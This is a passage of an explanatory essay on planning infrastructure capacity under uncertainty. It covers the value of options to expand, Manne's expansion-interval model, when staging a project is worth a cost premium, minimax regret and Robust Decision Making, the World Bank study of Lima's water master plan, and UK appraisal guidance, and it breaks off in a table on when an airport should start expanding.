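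Abate and colleagues value the improvement at about $362 billion, but almost all of that depends on their assumption that each megawatt-hour of shortage costs society $10,000. Their totals imply that the adaptive plan would be worth its extra cost even if a megawatt-hour of shortage cost only about $90.

But the $362 billion reflects the fixed plan's flaws as well as the value of flexibility. The plan left too little margin for dry years or high demand, much as the six-level garage was the wrong size. A fixed plan with a sensible reserve would have prevented some of the same shortages, though the published comparison does not show how many.

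*Balancing adaptability and predictability* (Wang, Estes and Richard, 2026) made a fairer comparison, using a fixed plan that already accounted for uncertainty. In its test problems, which involved buying tools for semiconductor factories, allowing one revision of the plan improved the result by 1.4% to 2.2%, and allowing any number of revisions added at most another 0.36%. *Adaptive Two-stage Stochastic Programming with an Application to Capacity Expansion Planning* (Basciftci, Ahmed and Gebraeel, 2019) also started from a fixed plan that accounted for uncertainty, this time for electricity generation. Giving each type of plant one well-chosen revision date cut costs by up to 21%.

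*A Flexible Multi-Facility Capacity Expansion Problem with Risk Aversion* (Zhao, Haskell and Cardin, 2019) cites improvements of 10% to 30% from flexible designs in industrial case studies. Researchers may tend to write up projects where flexibility helps, so an owner should not expect gains that large from an ordinary project. The factory results suggest that the gain can be very small when the fixed plan is already good.

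### What the calculations assume

All these values depend on assumed probabilities. If demand for the garage varied by much less than 50% around the forecast, the strong columns would be worth less, and if it hardly varied they might not be worth buying. Simulating futures from the assumed probabilities does not test them. Abate and colleagues judged their plans on new simulated futures, but generated them with the same model of demand and rainfall they had used for planning, so the results show how the plans perform if that model is right.

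The garage owner can also expand quickly. A new level opens the year after the owner pays for it, and Zhao and colleagues assume a negligible lead time. Basciftci and colleagues point out that nuclear and coal plants may need a commitment of more than five years. Delay would be expensive even at the garage. A full level earns $1.6 million a year after running costs, while putting off the $4.26 million construction bill for a year saves about $0.5 million at 12%. The owner therefore loses about $1.1 million for each year that a level opens late, if there are enough customers to fill it.

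Some models include the delay between investing in capacity and being able to use it. In *Learning a Non-linear Surrogate Model for Multistage Stochastic Transmission Planning* (2026), a power line enters service one stage after the investment. A long lead time reduces the value of an option but doesn't necessarily eliminate it, because the owner can still change stages that haven't started.

The simulated garage owner always checks demand, always has the money and planning permission to expand, and adds a level every time the trigger is met, but none of this may be true of real managers. In the plant example, an owner who waited a year and then built regardless of demand would have an expected NPV of £9.5m, less than from building immediately. An owner who waited and then failed to build in 58% of the cases where demand was high would do no better than one who built immediately.

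In the factory tests, however, revising the plan once achieved most of the available gain, provided that the timing could depend on events, so managers do not have to revise it constantly. The garage's trigger is not ideal. In the sample future above, the owner finishes with 1,800 spaces for 1,598 cars, so at least one added level is unnecessary in year 20. A better trigger could make the option worth more than the published $5.12 million.

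The value of flexibility also depends on the owner's attitude to risk. Zhao and colleagues prove that a flexible system is never worth more to a risk-averse owner than to one who cares only about the average outcome, and infer that cautious owners may pay less for flexibility. This inference does not hold for the garage, because a cautious owner would also value the fixed design less, since it can lose about twice as much as the flexible one.

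The last assumption is that the option is cheap. Strong columns add about $0.7 million, or 5%, to the cost of the ordinary four-level garage. By the published averages, they could add about $2.9 million, or 21%, before a fixed five-level garage did equally well. The margin may be smaller in practice, because 5% is a low price for columns that may have to carry nine levels. The model also assumes that a fifth level costs the same whether the owner builds it at the start or adds it later. A contractor working above a garage full of cars would probably charge more, and if building everything at once saved enough money, the fixed five-level garage would be the better choice.

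An owner can roughly check any quoted price for an option. Suppose there is a 40% chance of needing an expansion in ten years, and that having prepared for it would then be worth $10 million. The preparation is worth about $1.3 million today at a discount rate of 12%, and about $3 million at 3%. A public authority using the lower rate may therefore be right to pay for stronger foundations even when a private owner using the higher rate would not be.

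## When is it better to build everything at once?

Even a cheap option to expand may not be worth having if one large project costs much less per unit of capacity than several small ones. The owner may then do better to build enough at the start for many years of growth, and sometimes for all of it. Uncertainty about demand can favor building either more or less capacity at first.

### Building ahead of steady growth

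Manne (1961), in *Capacity Expansion and Probabilistic Growth*, studied how much excess capacity to build into a new pipeline, steel plant or motorway. The simplest version of the problem has no uncertainty at all. Demand grows by D units a year for ever, the owner must serve all of it, and capacity never wears out. Whenever the facility is full, the owner adds enough for the next t years, which is Dt units. Building x units costs

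k × x^a

where k is a constant and a value of a below 1 means that there are economies of scale. If a is 0.7, doubling the size adds 62% to the cost instead of 100%.

The owner repeats the same expansion every t years. At an annual discount rate r, the present cost of all the expansions is

k(Dt)^a × (1 + e^(−rt) + e^(−2rt) + …) = k(Dt)^a / (1 − e^(−rt))

A longer interval makes each expansion more expensive but postpones all the later ones. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the interval at which these effects balance:

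a = rt / (e^(rt) − 1)

With a = 0.7 and r = 5%, t is about 13.5 years. An owner with a perfect forecast would therefore make each expansion large enough for 13.5 years of growth, and on average would have spare capacity for nearly seven years of growth.

| a | Extra cost of doubling the size | Best interval at 3% (years) | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 52% | 31.6 | 18.9 | 9.5 |
| 0.7 | 62% | 22.5 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
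| 0.8 | 74% | 14.4 | 8.6 | 4.3 |
| 0.9 | 87% | 6.9 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

If there are no economies of scale, the best interval shrinks to nothing and the owner should add capacity continuously as demand grows.

Most sites have a final size, so suppose demand grows steadily for a known number of years and then stops. With a = 0.7 and a 5% discount rate, building everything at once is cheaper than any split into two stages if the growth lasts less than about 19 years. At 3% the limit is about 31 years, and at the 12% used for the parking garage it is about 8 years.

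The growth rate D does not appear in the formula for the interval between expansions, so faster growth should lead to larger expansions at the same interval. Companies do not always follow this pattern. Across 23 chemical products, companies in fast-growing markets expanded more often instead of building bigger plants. New plants did become larger over time as technology improved, but this happened regardless of market growth. The model is therefore more useful for choosing an expansion size than for predicting the size companies will choose.

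An owner doesn't need to find the exact optimum, because with a = 0.7 and a 5% discount rate, any interval from 7 to 24 years costs at most about 5% more than the best one. Very small expansions are much worse, and adding capacity every year would cost 63% more. In his MIT lectures, de Neufville draws the same lesson for industries such as electricity and chemicals, where he puts the best size at roughly 5 to 10 years of growth. In his example of a liquefied natural gas plant, the best first stage also gets larger as economies of scale increase.

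### Fluctuating demand and growth that may stop

Manne also let demand follow a random walk, rising on average but by an unpredictable amount each year. This uncertainty increases the best size for each expansion. The next expansion might be needed sooner or later than expected, and because of discounting, an early date adds more to its present cost than an equally late date subtracts. Later expansions therefore have a higher present cost on average than their expected dates suggest, so the owner gains by building more now and expanding less often.

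To calculate the new size, the analyst replaces r/D with a constant that Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000), in *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, use in their model of a power company:

λ = (√(D² + 2rσ²) − D) / σ²

Here σ is the standard deviation of a year's growth. The best expansion x satisfies a = λx / (e^(λx) − 1). Even large fluctuations in growth increase the best size only modestly. With a = 0.7 and r = 5%, it rises from 13.5 to 14.7 years of average growth if σ is twice the average growth, and to 16.1 years if σ is three times the average.

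In this calculation demand fluctuates around a trend that never changes, so every expansion eventually fills up. De Neufville warns that the risk is different if growth might stop. The owner could instead build for only 7 years of growth at first, then return to 13.5-year intervals if growth continues. Compared with the original plan, the first stage would cost 37% less, and the present cost of all the stages would be only about 1.5% higher if growth continued. Assuming growth either stops within the first seven years or never stops, the smaller start is cheaper on average when the chance of stopping exceeds about 7.5%.

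*Runway capacity expansion planning for public airports under demand uncertainty* also separates year-to-year volatility from crises, each of which causes a lasting drop in demand of a fixed percentage. Greater volatility makes the best expansion larger, but more frequent or more severe crises eventually make it smaller. At a two-runway airport with 2% annual growth, moving from low to medium uncertainty of both kinds reduces the best expansion from four runways to three. The model allows only one expansion, which exaggerates how much the airport should build at once, so the direction of these changes matters more than the number of runways.

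### Letting some demand go unmet

An owner who can leave some demand unserved for a while has a reason to expand later. Bar-Ilan and colleagues assume that each expansion has a fixed cost F, which is what creates the economies of scale, plus a constant cost per kilowatt. The company also pays q a year for each idle kilowatt and p a year for each kilowatt of unmet demand. With steady growth, no discounting and instant construction, it should wait until the shortage reaches

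√(2DFq / (p(p + q)))

and then add

√(2DF(p + q) / (pq))

In one example, demand grows by 350 megawatts a year, F is $100 million, q is $100 and p is $250. The company waits until it is short by 283 megawatts, then adds 990 each time. If it had to meet all demand at all times, it would add only 837.

If the penalty for unmet demand doubles to $500, the company expands when the shortage reaches 153 megawatts and adds 917 megawatts. Doubling the penalty also makes the company build earlier and smaller when the model includes discounting and an eight-year construction time. The plants are then about 200 megawatts smaller, judging by the changes Bar-Ilan and colleagues report, although they describe the plants as larger. So a severe penalty for shortages is a good reason to build early but a poor reason to build everything at once.

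### The highest premium worth paying for two stages

The owner in Manne's model expands every time the facility fills up. A company that isn't obliged to serve anyone can instead wait until demand or prices make an expansion profitable enough. Kort, Murto and Pawlina asked in *Uncertainty and Stepwise Investment* (2010) how much more such a company should be willing to pay to split a project in two.

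The complete project costs I if the company builds it at once, and I₁ + I₂ in two stages. The cost premium for splitting it is the amount by which

κ = (I₁ + I₂) / I

exceeds 1. Each stage earns a fixed share of the full project's revenue, which rises and falls with the market. Let γ be the first stage's share. Kort and colleagues compare each stage's revenue per pound of cost with that of the whole two-stage project. If the first stage takes a share α of the combined cost, the ratios are

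Π₁ = γ/α and Π₂ = (1 − γ)/(1 − α)

The company should split the project only if κ is below

[γ × Π₁^(β−1) + (1 − γ) × Π₂^(β−1)]^(1/(β−1))

The market enters through β:

β = ½ − μ/v² + √((½ − μ/v²)² + 2r/v²)

where μ is the market's average annual growth rate and v is its volatility, roughly the standard deviation of its yearly percentage change. A higher volatility gives a lower β.

Suppose each stage accounts for half the cost, the first yields 70% of the revenue, the discount rate is 5% and the market grows by 1.5% a year on average. Then Π₁ is 1.4 and Π₂ is 0.6. At a volatility of 0.2, β is 1.71 and the highest premium worth paying is about 14%. If the project costs £100m to build all at once, the company should split it only if the two stages together cost less than about £114m. At a volatility of 0.4, β falls to 1.30 and the highest premium falls to about 11%.

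With no uncertainty, the company could pay a premium of up to 23% to split the project. Kort and colleagues prove that this maximum premium always falls as volatility rises, but does not fall to zero. In this example it never drops below 8.6%, so a company that can split the project for a smaller premium should do so at any level of volatility.

### When the large project can wait too

In Kort and colleagues' model, the company can also delay the large project, which explains why this result seems to contradict the usual view that uncertainty favours flexibility. Suppose the complete project costs £100m, two equal stages cost £114m, and the full revenue is worth £150m at today's market level. The other assumptions are as before.

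| Plan | Value at volatility 0.2 (£m) | Value at volatility 0.4 (£m) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything now | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| First stage now, second at the best time | 59.9 | 68.9 |
| Everything at the best time | 62.6 | 84.4 |
| Each stage at its own best time | 62.7 | 83.7 |

If the company has to start now or never, the usual view holds. The two-stage plan is worth £9.9m more than building everything at once at the lower volatility and £18.9m more at the higher one, because only the two-stage plan includes an option to wait. If the company can choose when to start, both plans gain value from higher volatility, but building everything at once gains more and ends up slightly more valuable.

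Kort and colleagues give two explanations. First, as volatility rises, the value of either plan approaches the value of the full project's revenue, so the difference between the plans shrinks. Second, higher volatility makes a company more reluctant to commit. In the example above, the company should wait until a project's revenue is worth 2.4 times its cost at a volatility of 0.2, and 4.4 times at 0.4. A company that waits that long for each stage gains less from timing the stages separately.

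Staging is valuable in this model because growth is gradual. The first stage is more profitable per pound, so the company can build it while the market is still too small to justify the second. Slower growth or a higher discount rate increases the premium worth paying for staging, because the company would lose more by waiting until the market justified the whole project.

Some owners cannot delay construction, such as a city about to run out of water. De Neufville names the risk that competitors will take the market first, alongside economies of scale, as a main reason not to delay. If something has to open soon, uncertainty strengthens the case for a small first stage.

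The model also assumes that revenue from each stage rises in proportion to the market without limit. That might be true of a mine whose output sells at a fluctuating price, but a full car park earns no more when demand doubles unless the owner raises the charge. Kort and colleagues tested a version in which revenue rises only with the square root of the market. For a $100 project built in two to four stages, the highest premium then ranged from $40 to $117, compared with $3 to $17 when revenue rose in proportion. The early stages bring in more of the revenue in that version, so being able to build them first is worth more. Higher volatility still reduced the premium.

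### Choosing the size of each stage

Kort and colleagues fix the size of each stage in advance, whereas Chronopoulos, Hagspiel and Fleten (2017), in *Stepwise Investment and Capacity Sizing under Uncertainty*, let the company choose it. They confirm the earlier result for fixed sizes, but prove that when the company can choose, two stages are always worth more than one large project. Greater uncertainty still reduces the relative advantage of staging. The company also builds more capacity in total when it builds in stages.

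This result depends heavily on the assumed costs. Building K units costs cK + bK^g, with g above 1, so the cost per unit rises with size. Examples given to justify this include renewable power plants and a buyer so large that its orders push up prices. The value of c is also assumed to be lower for each stage than for the large project. In the numerical example, c is 15 for the first stage, 25 for the second and 30 for the large project.

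At a volatility of 0.2, their formulas give a large project of 5.5 units at a cost of 45 per unit. The two stages together provide 8.9 units at an average cost of 31. The company pays a premium for staging in the sense that the total cost is 11% higher, but it gets 62% more capacity. The first stage alone is worth twice as much as the large project. Staging's advantage is unsurprising given how much cheaper the stages are per unit.

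Chronopoulos and colleagues expect the result to hold with economies of scale too, but leave the proof to future work. The owner in Manne's model can also choose the size of every expansion, and still builds 13.5 years ahead. *Sequential Capacity Expansion Options* analyses a company that can choose both size and timing but must pay a fixed cost for each expansion. The company waits until the new capacity is worth more than its full cost by a sufficient margin, then adds a block of capacity. The freedom to choose the size of each stage helps, but an owner with strong economies of scale should use it to build a few large stages.

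### Long construction times

The random-walk calculation above assumes that new capacity is available as soon as the owner pays for it. Bar-Ilan and colleagues compared lead times of one and eight years for their power company, using a 5% discount rate and varying the standard deviation of annual demand growth from 10 to 450 megawatts.

With a one-year lead time, greater demand uncertainty delayed the next plant by about a year and increased its size from 920 to 1,270 megawatts. With an eight-year lead time, greater uncertainty led the company to start slightly earlier and barely changed the plant's size, if anything making it a little smaller.

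A company that can build quickly worries mainly about idle plant, because it can soon correct a shortage. When construction takes eight years, a shortage can grow for years before the next plant opens, so the company has reasons both to delay and to hurry, and these roughly cancel out. In this example, they cancel exactly if there is no discounting and the lead time is longer than about ten months.

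Long lead times therefore affect when the company should start building much more than how much it should build. It should count plants under construction along with those already running, and compare the total with the demand it expects when a new plant could open. *Capacity Expansion for Random Exponential Demand Growth with Lead Times* reaches a similar result for an owner who must guarantee a level of service. The owner starts each expansion when demand reaches a fixed proportion of capacity, including capacity on order, and then chooses its size as if there were no lead time.

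Uncertainty costs more when construction is slow. Without discounting, raising the standard deviation from 10 to 450 megawatts increased the power company's average annual costs by about $30 million when the lead time was eight years and $23 million when it was six months. An owner might therefore reasonably pay for designs, land or permits in advance to shorten the lead time of a later stage.

Private companies may still build too little because they do not bear the full harm of a shortage. *Equilibrium Capacity Expansion Under Stochastic Demand Growth* models a few competing energy companies with long lead times and finds that the market provides less capacity than is best for society.

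### The cost of coming back

All these models take the cost of splitting a project as given. In practice, much of that cost comes from bringing contractors back to a site that is now in use. According to *Diseconomies of Scale*, the contractor on a single large project can keep the same workforce on site for longer and may need only one camp. Connecting a large piece of electrical equipment may also take no longer than connecting a small one.

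An owner can work out how much these costs would have to be before building at once became cheaper. If including the second stage in the first contract would add A to the price, and the owner would otherwise build it T years later with probability P, deferring it is cheaper as long as the later price is below

A × (1 + r)^T / P

In the earlier terminal example, building the second half at the start adds £200m. If it is certain to be needed in year 10, waiting is cheaper at a 3% discount rate as long as building it then costs less than £269m, or 34% more. If the chance of needing it is only 60%, that limit rises to £448m. Remobilising a contractor could plausibly raise the cost by 34%, but would rarely more than double it. When a later stage is almost certain to follow within five years, a cost increase of only about 16% is enough to make building everything at once cheaper at the same discount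 rate.

A public authority should include the harm to people using the first stage in the cost of expanding later. Suppose that widening a road delays 40,000 vehicles a day by three minutes for 18 months. At £15 per vehicle-hour, the delay costs about £16m. Contractors working beside traffic or passengers may also have to work at night or in short shifts, which raises their price.

Seeking approval for each stage adds expense and risk, since a planning authority that approved the first stage may refuse the second. In the terminal example, a one-in-five chance of refusal would reduce the trigger plan's expected NPV from £228m to about £203m. Building everything at the start would do better only if the chance of refusal were nearly 70% or higher. Where possible, the owner can seek permission for the full size at the outset and build only part of it at first.

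Construction inflation can matter more than either of these costs. The NPV calculation already leaves out general inflation, but if construction prices rise faster than other prices, deferring a stage saves less. In Manne's formula, the analyst subtracts this extra inflation from the discount rate. With a = 0.7 and a discount rate of 5%, extra inflation of 2% a year increases the best interval from 13.5 to 22.5 years. With the same extra inflation and a discount rate of 3%, the interval would be about 68 years, which for most facilities means building everything at once if the growth is certain. Falling costs favour smaller stages, and de Neufville points out that builders who learn from each unit can make later ones more cheaply.

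An owner can also build some parts of a facility at full size from the start and add others later. *Optimal Sizing and Timing of Modular Capacity Expansions*, by Porteus, Angelus and Wood, models a facility whose owner builds an outer shell with the first module and adds more modules inside it later. The shell's size limits how much the owner can ever add. Similarly, a railway might dig an underground station to its full length at the start, because lengthening it under a working line would be very expensive, but buy extra trains only when passengers need them.

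## How can a plan be chosen when the probabilities are unknown?

The best interval between expansions and the value of an option both depend on how likely demand is to grow, stall or fluctuate. An owner who doesn't trust any estimate of these probabilities can still list the futures that seem possible, work out what each plan would cost in each one, and look for a plan that wouldn't be a very expensive mistake in any of them.

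### A table of regrets

Suppose an owner has three plans. The costs below are present values in millions of pounds and include the harm from any shortage. The figure in brackets is the plan's regret, which is its cost minus the lowest cost among the three plans in the same future.

| Plan | Low demand | Middle demand | High demand | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build all now | 100 (45) | 100 (5) | 100 (0) | 45 |
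| Staged | 60 (5) | 95 (0) | 115 (15) | 15 |
| Small only | 55 (0) | 110 (15) | 190 (90) | 90 |

Building in stages costs 60 if demand is low, because the owner never builds the later stages. It costs 115 if demand is high, because splitting the project loses some economies of scale. The small facility is the cheapest plan if demand is low, but shortages make it very expensive if demand is high.

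Under the minimax regret rule, the owner picks the plan whose largest regret is smallest. Here that plan is staging, which is cheapest only in the middle future but never costs much more than the cheapest plan.

The rule uses no probabilities, but the owner can work out which probabilities would favour a different plan. Let L, M and H be the chances of low, middle and high demand. Building everything now is cheaper on average than staging if

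40L + 5M < 15H

Since the three chances add up to 1, this is the same as

H > 0.25 + 1.75L

If low demand is impossible, staging is cheaper on average unless the chance of high demand is above 25%. If low demand has a 10% chance, that threshold rises to 42.5%. Once the chance of low demand exceeds about 27%, staging is cheaper on average whatever the chance of high demand.

For the small facility to be cheaper on average than staging, L must be above 0.75 + 3H. Even with no chance of high demand, the owner would have to be more than 75% sure that demand will be low. With a 5% chance of high demand, that figure rises to 90%.

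### Robust Decision Making

A water system or a road network depends on too many uncertain factors to fit in a three-column table. Robust Decision Making (RDM), which grew out of work at the American research institute RAND, uses a computer model to test plans in hundreds or thousands of possible futures.

The analysts first agree with the decision-makers on which plans to test, what counts as success and which uncertainties might matter. They then test each plan against many futures, each a combination of values such as demand 20% above today's and river flow 30% below. A computer draws these values from across the whole plausible range, and nobody has to say how likely any of them is.

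Next, the analysts look for the conditions in which a plan fails, a step called scenario discovery. A computer separates the successes from the failures and searches for a simple description of the failures, such as "demand above 1,000 and flow down by more than a fifth". In *The Use of Scenarios in Transport Modelling and Appraisal*, a 2026 review for the UK Department for Transport, Rohr and Batley point out that RDM identifies the critical uncertainties through this analysis, whereas in ordinary scenario planning people choose them at the outset.

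The analysts then revise the plan for those conditions, perhaps by adding a project or tying one to a trigger, and test it again. After several rounds, they show the decision-makers what each plan costs and under which conditions it still fails. They report cost, reliability and fairness separately because people may disagree about how much weight each deserves.

Info-gap analysis, one of five methods described in the Department for Transport's *TAG Uncertainty Toolkit* (2026), measures how wrong a best estimate can be before a plan fails. Suppose the best estimate is 10 million passengers a year. Plan A works with anything from 7 to 13 million and plan B with anything from 9 to 16 million. Plan A still works if the estimate is wrong by 30% in either direction, but plan B is only sure to work if the error is 10% or less. Plan A therefore counts as more robust, even though plan B works over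 a wider range. The result depends heavily on the best estimate, which is a weakness if nobody trusts that estimate.

In decision scaling, a method developed for water planning, the analyst first finds the change in climate at which a different plan would become better, then consults climate projections to judge whether such a change is plausible. Planners have used the method on the Great Lakes and in the Niger basin.

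### Lima's master plan

Lima has almost 10 million people, gets about 6 millimetres of rain a year, and depends mainly on three rivers for its water. Its water utility, SEDAPAL, had a master plan to build 12 projects by 2040 for $2.3 billion, and was considering two more for about $400 million. The plan assumed that recent social and economic trends would continue and that the climate would not change.

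In a World Bank study, *Robust Decision-Making in the Water Sector*, Kalra, Groves and colleagues (2015) tested all 14 projects with a method based mainly on RDM. SEDAPAL defined success as meeting at least 90% of demand at least 90% of the time, measured monthly. Demand in 2040 could be anywhere from 730 to 1,790 million cubic metres a year. It was 855 million at the time of the study, and SEDAPAL projected that it would reach 1,125 million. As in decision scaling, the analysts adjusted historical river flows by −60% to +90%, the range of rainfall changes in climate models.

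They combined these ranges into 300 futures using Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each range into equal slices and draws one value from every slice. They considered each future twice, for a total of 600 cases, because three of the projects faced legal or environmental obstacles and SEDAPAL might not be able to build them.

The existing system only just met the standard. In 2040 it would fail whenever demand exceeded about 920 million cubic metres, regardless of river flows. Building everything would meet SEDAPAL's projected demand if river flows did not decline, but would not be enough in many of the drier or higher-demand futures.

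The 14 projects can be combined in more than 16,000 ways. For each future, a computer picked the projects that would supply the most water for 50%, 75% or 100% of the full budget. The analysts then ran the most frequently chosen combinations through the model of the whole system, because projects can interfere with each other. The proposed Autisha reservoir, for example, would draw on the same river as a $1.6 million expansion of the Atarjea treatment plant, and in dry futures the reservoir would reduce the city's total supply.

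If SEDAPAL could build the difficult projects, ten projects costing $1.83 billion would meet the standard in every future where the full $2.48 billion programme would. (The full programme has 13 projects because two of the 14 are alternatives to each other.) Six projects costing $1.24 billion would be enough if demand matched the projection and river flows did not fall.

| Recommendation | Projects | Cost ($m) |
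|---|---|---|
| Start now | Atarjea and Lurín treatment plants; Pomacocha reservoir with the Huachipa treatment plant | 794 |
| Decide later | Seven projects, depending on obstacles, demand and river flow | 1,033 |
| Defer beyond 2040 | Autisha, Pun Run and San Antonio reservoirs with their treatment plants; Ventanilla desalination plant | 852, or 652 without Pun Run, the alternative to San Antonio |

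Kalra and colleagues estimate that SEDAPAL could save 25%, or more than $600 million, by leaving out the deferred projects. The study does not show that SEDAPAL has saved this money, and any deferred project it builds after 2040 will only have been postponed.

The method also showed where more construction would barely help. Two of the difficult projects, the Cañete transfer and the Chosica treatment plant with its tunnel, would bring water to the centre and east of the city. Without them, the system would generally be reliable only if demand stayed below SEDAPAL's projection. Spending more than $1.24 billion on the other projects would make the system reliable in just one more of the 300 futures. The analysts therefore advised SEDAPAL to start removing the obstacles early and to develop ways of reducing demand.

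Kalra and colleagues call the first three projects "no-regret" because every combination worth building includes them. That label is too strong, because if demand stayed near 855 million cubic metres and the rivers did not shrink, the existing system would be enough and SEDAPAL would have spent $794 million unnecessarily. The Pomacocha and Huachipa scheme, which accounts for $767 million of that, is a reasonable bet on growth in a city with a million poorly served residents. The study also left out efficiency measures, which might have allowed SEDAPAL to delay the scheme.

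Some of the saving may be due more to modelling than to RDM. SEDAPAL had previously relied mainly on expert judgement to rank its projects and had no model of the whole system. Even with a single forecast, such a model might have shown that northern Lima had more projects than it needed.

### Adding a plan that nobody would choose

One weakness of a regret table is that adding a plan that is not chosen can change which of the other plans is recommended. Suppose the earlier example gains a fourth plan, a much larger facility that would also serve neighbouring towns. Its cost, after deducting income from those towns, is 160 if demand is low, 120 in the middle future and 65 if demand is high. Its largest regret is 105, so it is not chosen. But it lowers the best available cost under high demand to 65, which raises staging's regret in that future from 15 to 50. Building everything now, with a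 largest regret of 45, becomes the recommended plan, although its cost and staging's are unchanged.

A promoter could exploit this by adding plans that would never be carried out. The owner should therefore include only plans that it could and would carry out, then remove them one at a time to see whether the choice changes. If the larger facility is a real possibility, the new ranking is easier to defend, because staging the project would mean giving up a gain under high demand. The owner can also avoid the problem by setting a cost limit, because whether a plan stays within £100 million does not depend on which other plans are in the table.

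### Choosing a measure of robustness

A cost limit is one of several measures of robustness, and these measures can rank plans differently. The table applies five of them to the original three plans.

| Measure | Build all now | Staged | Small only | Best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest cost | 100 | 115 | 190 | Build all now |
| Largest regret | 45 | 15 | 90 | Staged |
| Average cost, futures equally likely | 100 | 90 | 118 | Staged |
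| Futures costing 100 or less | 3 | 2 | 1 | Build all now |
| Futures costing 95 or less | 0 | 2 | 1 | Staged |

Lowering the cost limit from 100 to 95 changes the result. Rohr and Batley found that many agencies recommend robustness but none specifies how to measure it, so planners could pick a measure that favours the scheme they prefer.

RDM analysts usually apply several measures and look for a plan that does well on most of them. When the measures disagree, the owner has to decide which outcome it most wants to avoid. A utility that would go bankrupt if it spent more than £100 million should build everything now. One that can borrow another £15 million has good reason to prefer staging, which saves £40 million if demand is low.

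### Likelihood hidden in the range of futures

Someone has to decide which futures to include, and this brings back judgements of likelihood, because leaving out a future has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If the owner leaves low demand out of the original table, the largest regret is 5 for building everything now and 15 for staging, so the choice switches from staging to building everything now.

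Counting the futures in which a plan succeeds has a similar problem because it gives every future the same weight. The middle of Lima's demand range is 1,260 million cubic metres, well above SEDAPAL's projection. A count of futures spread evenly across that range would therefore favour plans suited to high demand.

Some conclusions hold whatever the probabilities are. Lima's ten projects succeeded in every future where the full programme did and cost less, so no weighting of those 300 futures would make the full programme the better way to meet the standard. This is a stronger argument than the usual one, which is that people can more easily agree that something might happen than on how likely it is. The usual argument is true, but it does not settle how wide the range of futures should be.

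In other cases, analysts can report the conditions under which a plan fails and the switching value at which another plan becomes better, such as the 27% chance of low demand in the regret example. Decision-makers can then debate one figure instead of a full set of probabilities.

### Are the methods worth their cost?

These methods take time and skilled staff. In Lima, each run of the model took five minutes, so testing one plan in 300 futures would have taken 25 hours in sequence. The analysts rented enough computing power to do up to 100 runs at once. The work still lasted from December 2013 to March 2015, with calls between the analysts and SEDAPAL's staff at least once a week.

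That is a modest effort for a $2.7 billion programme but would be excessive for a car park. The Department for Transport expects such methods to be worthwhile when uncertainty is deep, the owner has many options, and the system's complexity makes the results of each option hard to predict.

Transport planners face a particular difficulty because many of their models run slowly and need new data files for every run. Rohr and Batley describe a Norwegian project that planned to run models under different scenarios to test ways of decarbonising transport. It ran short of time and money, so the researchers had to assess robustness by judgement instead.

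One option is to use simpler models. The UK's National Infrastructure Commission argued in 2022 that testing many simple scenarios is a better use of analysts' time than modelling a few in detail. The evidence for this is mixed. Ives and colleagues, whose work Rohr and Batley summarise, compared a simpler national model with the Department for Transport's own models over 25 years. Rail growth was similar, at 11% to 27% in the simpler model and 11% to 33% in the Department's. Road growth was 30% to 45% in the simpler model and 21% to 34% in the Department's, so the ranges barely overlapped. A simpler model may be good enough to rule out weak plans, but an owner should check the remaining ones with a more detailed model.

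Costs may also fall as analysts reuse earlier work. *Water Infrastructure Planning for the Uncertain Future in Latin America* presents a version of RDM designed to save time and money, and applies it to Mendoza, Argentina.

### Who uses these methods?

Water agencies have used these methods the most. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California used RDM to evaluate its long-term plan, and the US Bureau of Reclamation used it in a study of supply and demand in the Colorado basin. Planners in the Netherlands have applied a related method, adaptation pathways, to flood control. After the study of the Lima utility's master plan, the World Bank's *Preparing for Future Droughts in Lima, Peru* (2019) tested the utility's drought plan in a similar way. Analysts have also studied Monterrey, Mexico City and La Paz.

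In transport, these methods are still new. Rohr and Batley considered 117 papers and reports, reviewed the 22 most relevant, and found none that showed scenario analysis affecting a decision. This does not prove that the analysis had no effect, because officials rarely publish accounts of how they changed their minds. But there is still little evidence that it leads to better projects. Kalra and colleagues, reporting on their own project, say their work helped SEDAPAL win the support of regulators and budget agencies.

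### What official guidance requires

UK guidance requires appraisers to test for uncertainty but does not require robust decision making (RDM). At a minimum, HM Treasury expects sensitivity analysis and switching values for the preferred option, such as the point at which another shortlisted option becomes better. For more complex proposals, it lists four advanced methods: scenario analysis, decision trees, real options analysis and simulation with assumed probabilities.

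If a proposal's appraisal period runs to 2040 or beyond, analysts must also consider at least two climate scenarios, with warming of 2°C and 4°C. Under the UK government's *Accounting for the effects of climate change*, they should prominently show how the 4°C scenario affects value for money.

The Department for Transport requires scenario analysis for every scheme, although a written discussion is enough for some. Schemes with a larger likely impact, which depends partly on cost, need more analysis. For high-impact schemes, typically those costing more than £500 million, promoters preparing an outline or full business case should calculate how every shortlisted option performs in the scenarios that matter most to the decision. For schemes costing less than about £50 million, a high-growth and a low-growth scenario may be enough.

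Promoters can write their own scenarios or use the Department for Transport's seven ready-made ones, which vary population, the economy, technology and travel habits. The Department's *Summary of upcoming changes to uncertainty scenario guidance* (2025) says that the December 2025 set is the last in its current format and that new guidance will take the next few years to develop. The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries says in *Shaping the future under uncertainty* that practical, consistent methods remain difficult to develop.

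The Department's minimum range for these scenarios is growth in traffic or trips 50% above and below the growth in the core forecast. If the core forecast has traffic growing by 20%, the scenarios could use growth of 10% and 30%, which would put traffic only about 8% below or above the core forecast. Road forecasts in the largest archive were off by about twice that on average. Those errors include local surprises, which the Department asks promoters to consider separately, but a promoter who tests only the minimum range could still miss outcomes that have been common in the past.

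The Department also tells analysts to give all scenarios equal prominence and not to suggest that one is more likely than another. Yet it asks them to state how likely the scheme is to fall into each value-for-money category, from poor to high, and leaves the weighting to their judgement. An analyst who follows both instructions still has to estimate probabilities, and should show the weights used so that others can challenge them.

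Other countries and institutions generally require less. Dutch guidelines call for at least two scenarios, which Rohr and Batley say is more than is typical elsewhere. The European Investment Bank requires three: a base case, a pessimistic case and one in which the project just misses the acceptable return.

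## When should the next stage be started?

A plan that postpones projects, as the Lima study advised for seven, needs a rule for when to start them. If the owner waits until a facility is full, the next stage will open late by its entire lead time, but building at the first sign of growth gives up much of the saving from staging.

### Counting back from a full airport

Suppose an airport serves 8 million passengers a year, has room for 10 million and needs five years to expand. At a steady annual growth rate g, it fills up in

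ln(10/8) / ln(1 + g)

years, and the owner has to decide five years before that.

| Annual growth | Years until full | Time left to decide | Traffic at which to start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11.3 | 6.3 years | 9.1 million |
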